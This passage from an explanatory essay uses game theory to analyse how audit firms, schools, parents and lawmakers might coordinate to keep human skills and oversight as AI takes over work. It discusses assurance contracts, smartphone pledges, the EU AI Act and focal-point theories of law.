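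The working group warned that mathematicians could permanently lose their understanding of parts of the field, and advised them to consider whether to use some tools at all, even if avoiding them meant slower results. But a mathematician can delegate an entire proof to AI and still follow the recommendations by disclosing it and taking responsibility for the result. The human author would then get all the credit, since AI can't receive any. The declaration also isn't an assurance contract, because it sets no threshold of signatures, and it has no penalties to enforce it.

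Its growing list of signatories does show that thousands of mathematicians want the same norms, which may help establish a focal point. But some refused to sign because they thought an AI system that produced a valid proof should sometimes count as its author, according to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. Like the audit firms that disagree about staffing rules, people who agree that a norm is needed may disagree about what it should be.

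### Pledges that wait for other signers

An *assurance contract* is a pledge that binds its signers only once enough others have signed. Suppose 100 audit firms have the payoffs of the second version and all delegate, so each gets 2. A professional body offers a contract to keep human checkers that takes effect when 70 firms have signed. A firm risks nothing by signing, because it can go on delegating if fewer than 70 sign. If exactly 70 sign, each signer gets about 2.8 by keeping its checkers and would get only 2.7 by delegating, so the contract needs no penalties. The other 30 firms would also do better to join.

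In the first version, a prisoner's dilemma, the same contract would fail without enforcement. With 70 firms keeping, a signer still gets 2.8 but could get 4.1 by secretly delegating. A firm that expected 70 others to sign would also prefer to stay out. An assurance contract can therefore remove the fear of being the only firm to keep, but not the incentive to cheat.

Even in the assurance game, firms may not bother to sign if they expect the contract to fail. To solve this, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998) that the organizer promise to pay everyone who signed if too few others do. Suppose a contract for ten firms takes effect only if all ten sign. If it fails, each signer receives 0.5 and all ten firms delegate.

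| | The other nine all sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm signs** | 4 | 2.5 |
| **This firm refuses** | 2 | 2 |

Signing is now a dominant strategy, and if every firm understands this, all ten sign and the organizer pays nothing. The contract works even with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that refuses to sign cancels it for everyone and has no chance to delegate while the others hold back. The organizer could charge a fee, since each firm gains 2 when the contract takes effect.

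The contract's weakness is that everyone must sign. If one firm refuses on principle, the organizer owes the other nine a total of 4.5 and there is no pact. If nine signatures are enough, a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would prefer to be the tenth, because it could delegate while the others did not. In a prisoner's dilemma, a court must also be able to tell whether the signers have kept their word. This is easier with the public goods Tabarrok designed the contract for, such as a park or a bridge, because people contribute money and anyone can check that it has arrived.

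Parents have tried simpler versions with smartphones. Wait Until 8th is a pledge that began in Texas in 2017. Families who sign it promise not to give a child a smartphone until at least the end of eighth grade, at about 14, though the child may have a basic phone for calls and texts. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade and school have signed. Tens of thousands of families have signed.

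Ten families are easier to find than a whole grade, but they may not be enough. If ten children in a grade of 100 are pledged, up to 90 others might have smartphones. A parent who will hold out only if half the grade does would still want to give in after the pledge takes effect. Ten families could be enough, though, if they include those of the child's closest friends, since a child without a phone mainly misses out on contact with those friends.

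The British campaign Smartphone Free Childhood started its Parent Pact in 2024. Parents promise not to give their child a smartphone until at least the end of Year 9, at about age 14, and can see how many others at the school have signed. The pact has no threshold, so any reassurance comes from the published count. By early 2025 it had about 100,000 sign-ups at some 11,500 schools, an average of only about nine per school, spread over several year groups. The count reassures parents at schools where many have signed, but where only two or three have, it may mainly show them how few others have joined.

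No controlled study appears to have tested whether either pledge delays when children get smartphones. Parents who sign may be those who would have waited anyway, so even a high rate of kept promises would be weak evidence that the pledge works. A better test would compare similar schools just above and just below the threshold of ten families.

Pledges about smartphones are also easier to check than pledges about AI. Parents and children soon learn who in a class has a phone, so they notice when a family breaks its promise and are reassured when others keep theirs. A child whose family has promised to keep AI out of homework could still use it on any laptop, perhaps without the parents knowing. A pledge covering work in a supervised homework club would be much easier to verify, though it would protect only the skills practiced there.

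Employers don't seem to have made any comparable conditional pledge to keep human reviewers. The closest example is the labor agreement that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023, which set a minimum number of writers for many television series, rising with the number of episodes. It also barred studios from requiring writers to use AI and required studios to tell writers when material they were given came from AI. The staffing minimum was mainly a response to shrinking writing teams rather than to AI, but it solved the same problem. Competing studios accepted the limit together, and the union could enforce it because its members knew how many writers worked on each show.

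### What the law requires of human overseers

The European Union's 2024 AI Act contains the most prominent legal duty to keep people in charge of AI. The duty covers "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use to screen job applicants, banks use to judge borrowers and schools use to mark exams. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organizations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

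These duties have not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. For most listed uses, such as hiring and credit, the date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Firms that trained overseers early have paid for the training sooner than their rivals have to. The next time legislators announce a date, firms may wait to see whether it holds before believing that others are preparing for it.

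The duties also cover only listed high-risk uses, which include neither an ordinary audit firm's AI nor a student's chatbot. Where the duties apply, the overseer has to understand the system well enough to notice when it goes wrong, but the Act doesn't set a general number of overseers or require anyone to be able to do the work without AI. A bank could comply and still lose most of its experienced loan officers. A tax on automation would at least be based on payroll records, which are harder to fake than attentive oversight.

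Schools can make rules faster than legislators, but they have less power over what happens at home. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023, though students could still reach it on their own phones. The schools dropped the policy four months later.

Still, students say a ban would influence them. In the Middlebury survey, 52.5 percent said they would be likely to use AI in a class that allowed it freely, compared with 13.3 percent in a class that banned it. Each student answered for several policies in a row, which may have exaggerated the difference. In an experiment by Carvajal and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes cite, each student considered only one policy, and a ban reduced intended use by 20.7 percentage points among men and 37.2 among women.

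These are statements of intent, and students who hide AI use from classmates may not admit to a survey that they would break a rule. Even if their answers are accurate, a 13 percent minority can matter a lot. Some Middlebury students called bans unfair because those who obey fall behind those who use AI secretly. A student in an assurance game will follow a ban that nobody enforces only as long as secret users seem few.

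### How a law can reassure people

A law can change behavior even when the threat of punishment is weak. The legal scholar Richard McAdams gave one reason in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000). Suppose two drivers approach a crossing, and each would like to go first but wants above all to avoid a crash. A yield sign facing one of them makes one outcome stand out, in which that driver yields and the other goes first. Each expects the other to act on the sign, so both do the same, even if neither is thinking about the police.

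In a later experiment, McAdams and Janice Nadler had people play a game with the same structure as the drivers' problem. They found that even an unenforced message made players more likely to reach the outcome it suggested. The theory requires a game with more than one equilibrium, so it doesn't apply to a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

A law on human checking could help willing firms by assuring each of them that the others had received the same instruction, which a private promise can't do. It would also settle which rule to follow, ending disputes like the one between large and small audit firms over staffing. A legislature can impose a rule on firms that would never have agreed on one, although those that wanted a different rule may be less eager to comply.

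Most industries probably contain some firms that would delegate whatever others did and some that would keep if enough others kept. A light penalty can have a large effect in such a mixture. Suppose 40 percent of audit firms have the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and 60 percent have those of the assurance game. With no law, the first group delegates. The second group delegates once more than one-third of firms do, so it follows, and no firm keeps.

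If the law imposes an expected penalty of 0.5 on delegating, the first group still delegates because it gains 0.9 even after the penalty. But the second group's switching point rises from one-third to one-half, so its members, who make up 60 percent of firms, can keep human checking as long as they expect one another to. Deterring the first group would require an expected penalty above 1, even if everyone expected full compliance.

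If more than half of the firms were in the first group, the second group would delegate too, despite the light penalty. Universal delegation also remains an equilibrium, so lawmakers have to introduce the penalty while the second group is still keeping, or else persuade its members that the others are about to return to keeping. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, so if inspectors catch one delegator in ten, an expected penalty of 0.5 requires a fine of 5, more than a firm earns when every firm keeps.

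A small fine can also backfire. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centers, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents seem to have begun treating lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff. Audit firms might likewise treat a modest fine for having no competent checkers as the price of delegating to AI. They would be less likely to see the suspension of an auditor's right to sign accounts that way.

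Regulators could also raise the chance of catching delegators by testing for competence instead of looking for AI use. An inspector who can't tell how a firm produced last year's audits can still give its staff accounts with planted errors and watch them work without AI, as in a proctored exam. Airline pilots already take similar tests. Autopilots fly most of a typical flight, but pilots must regularly show an examiner in a simulator that they can handle the aircraft when the automation fails.
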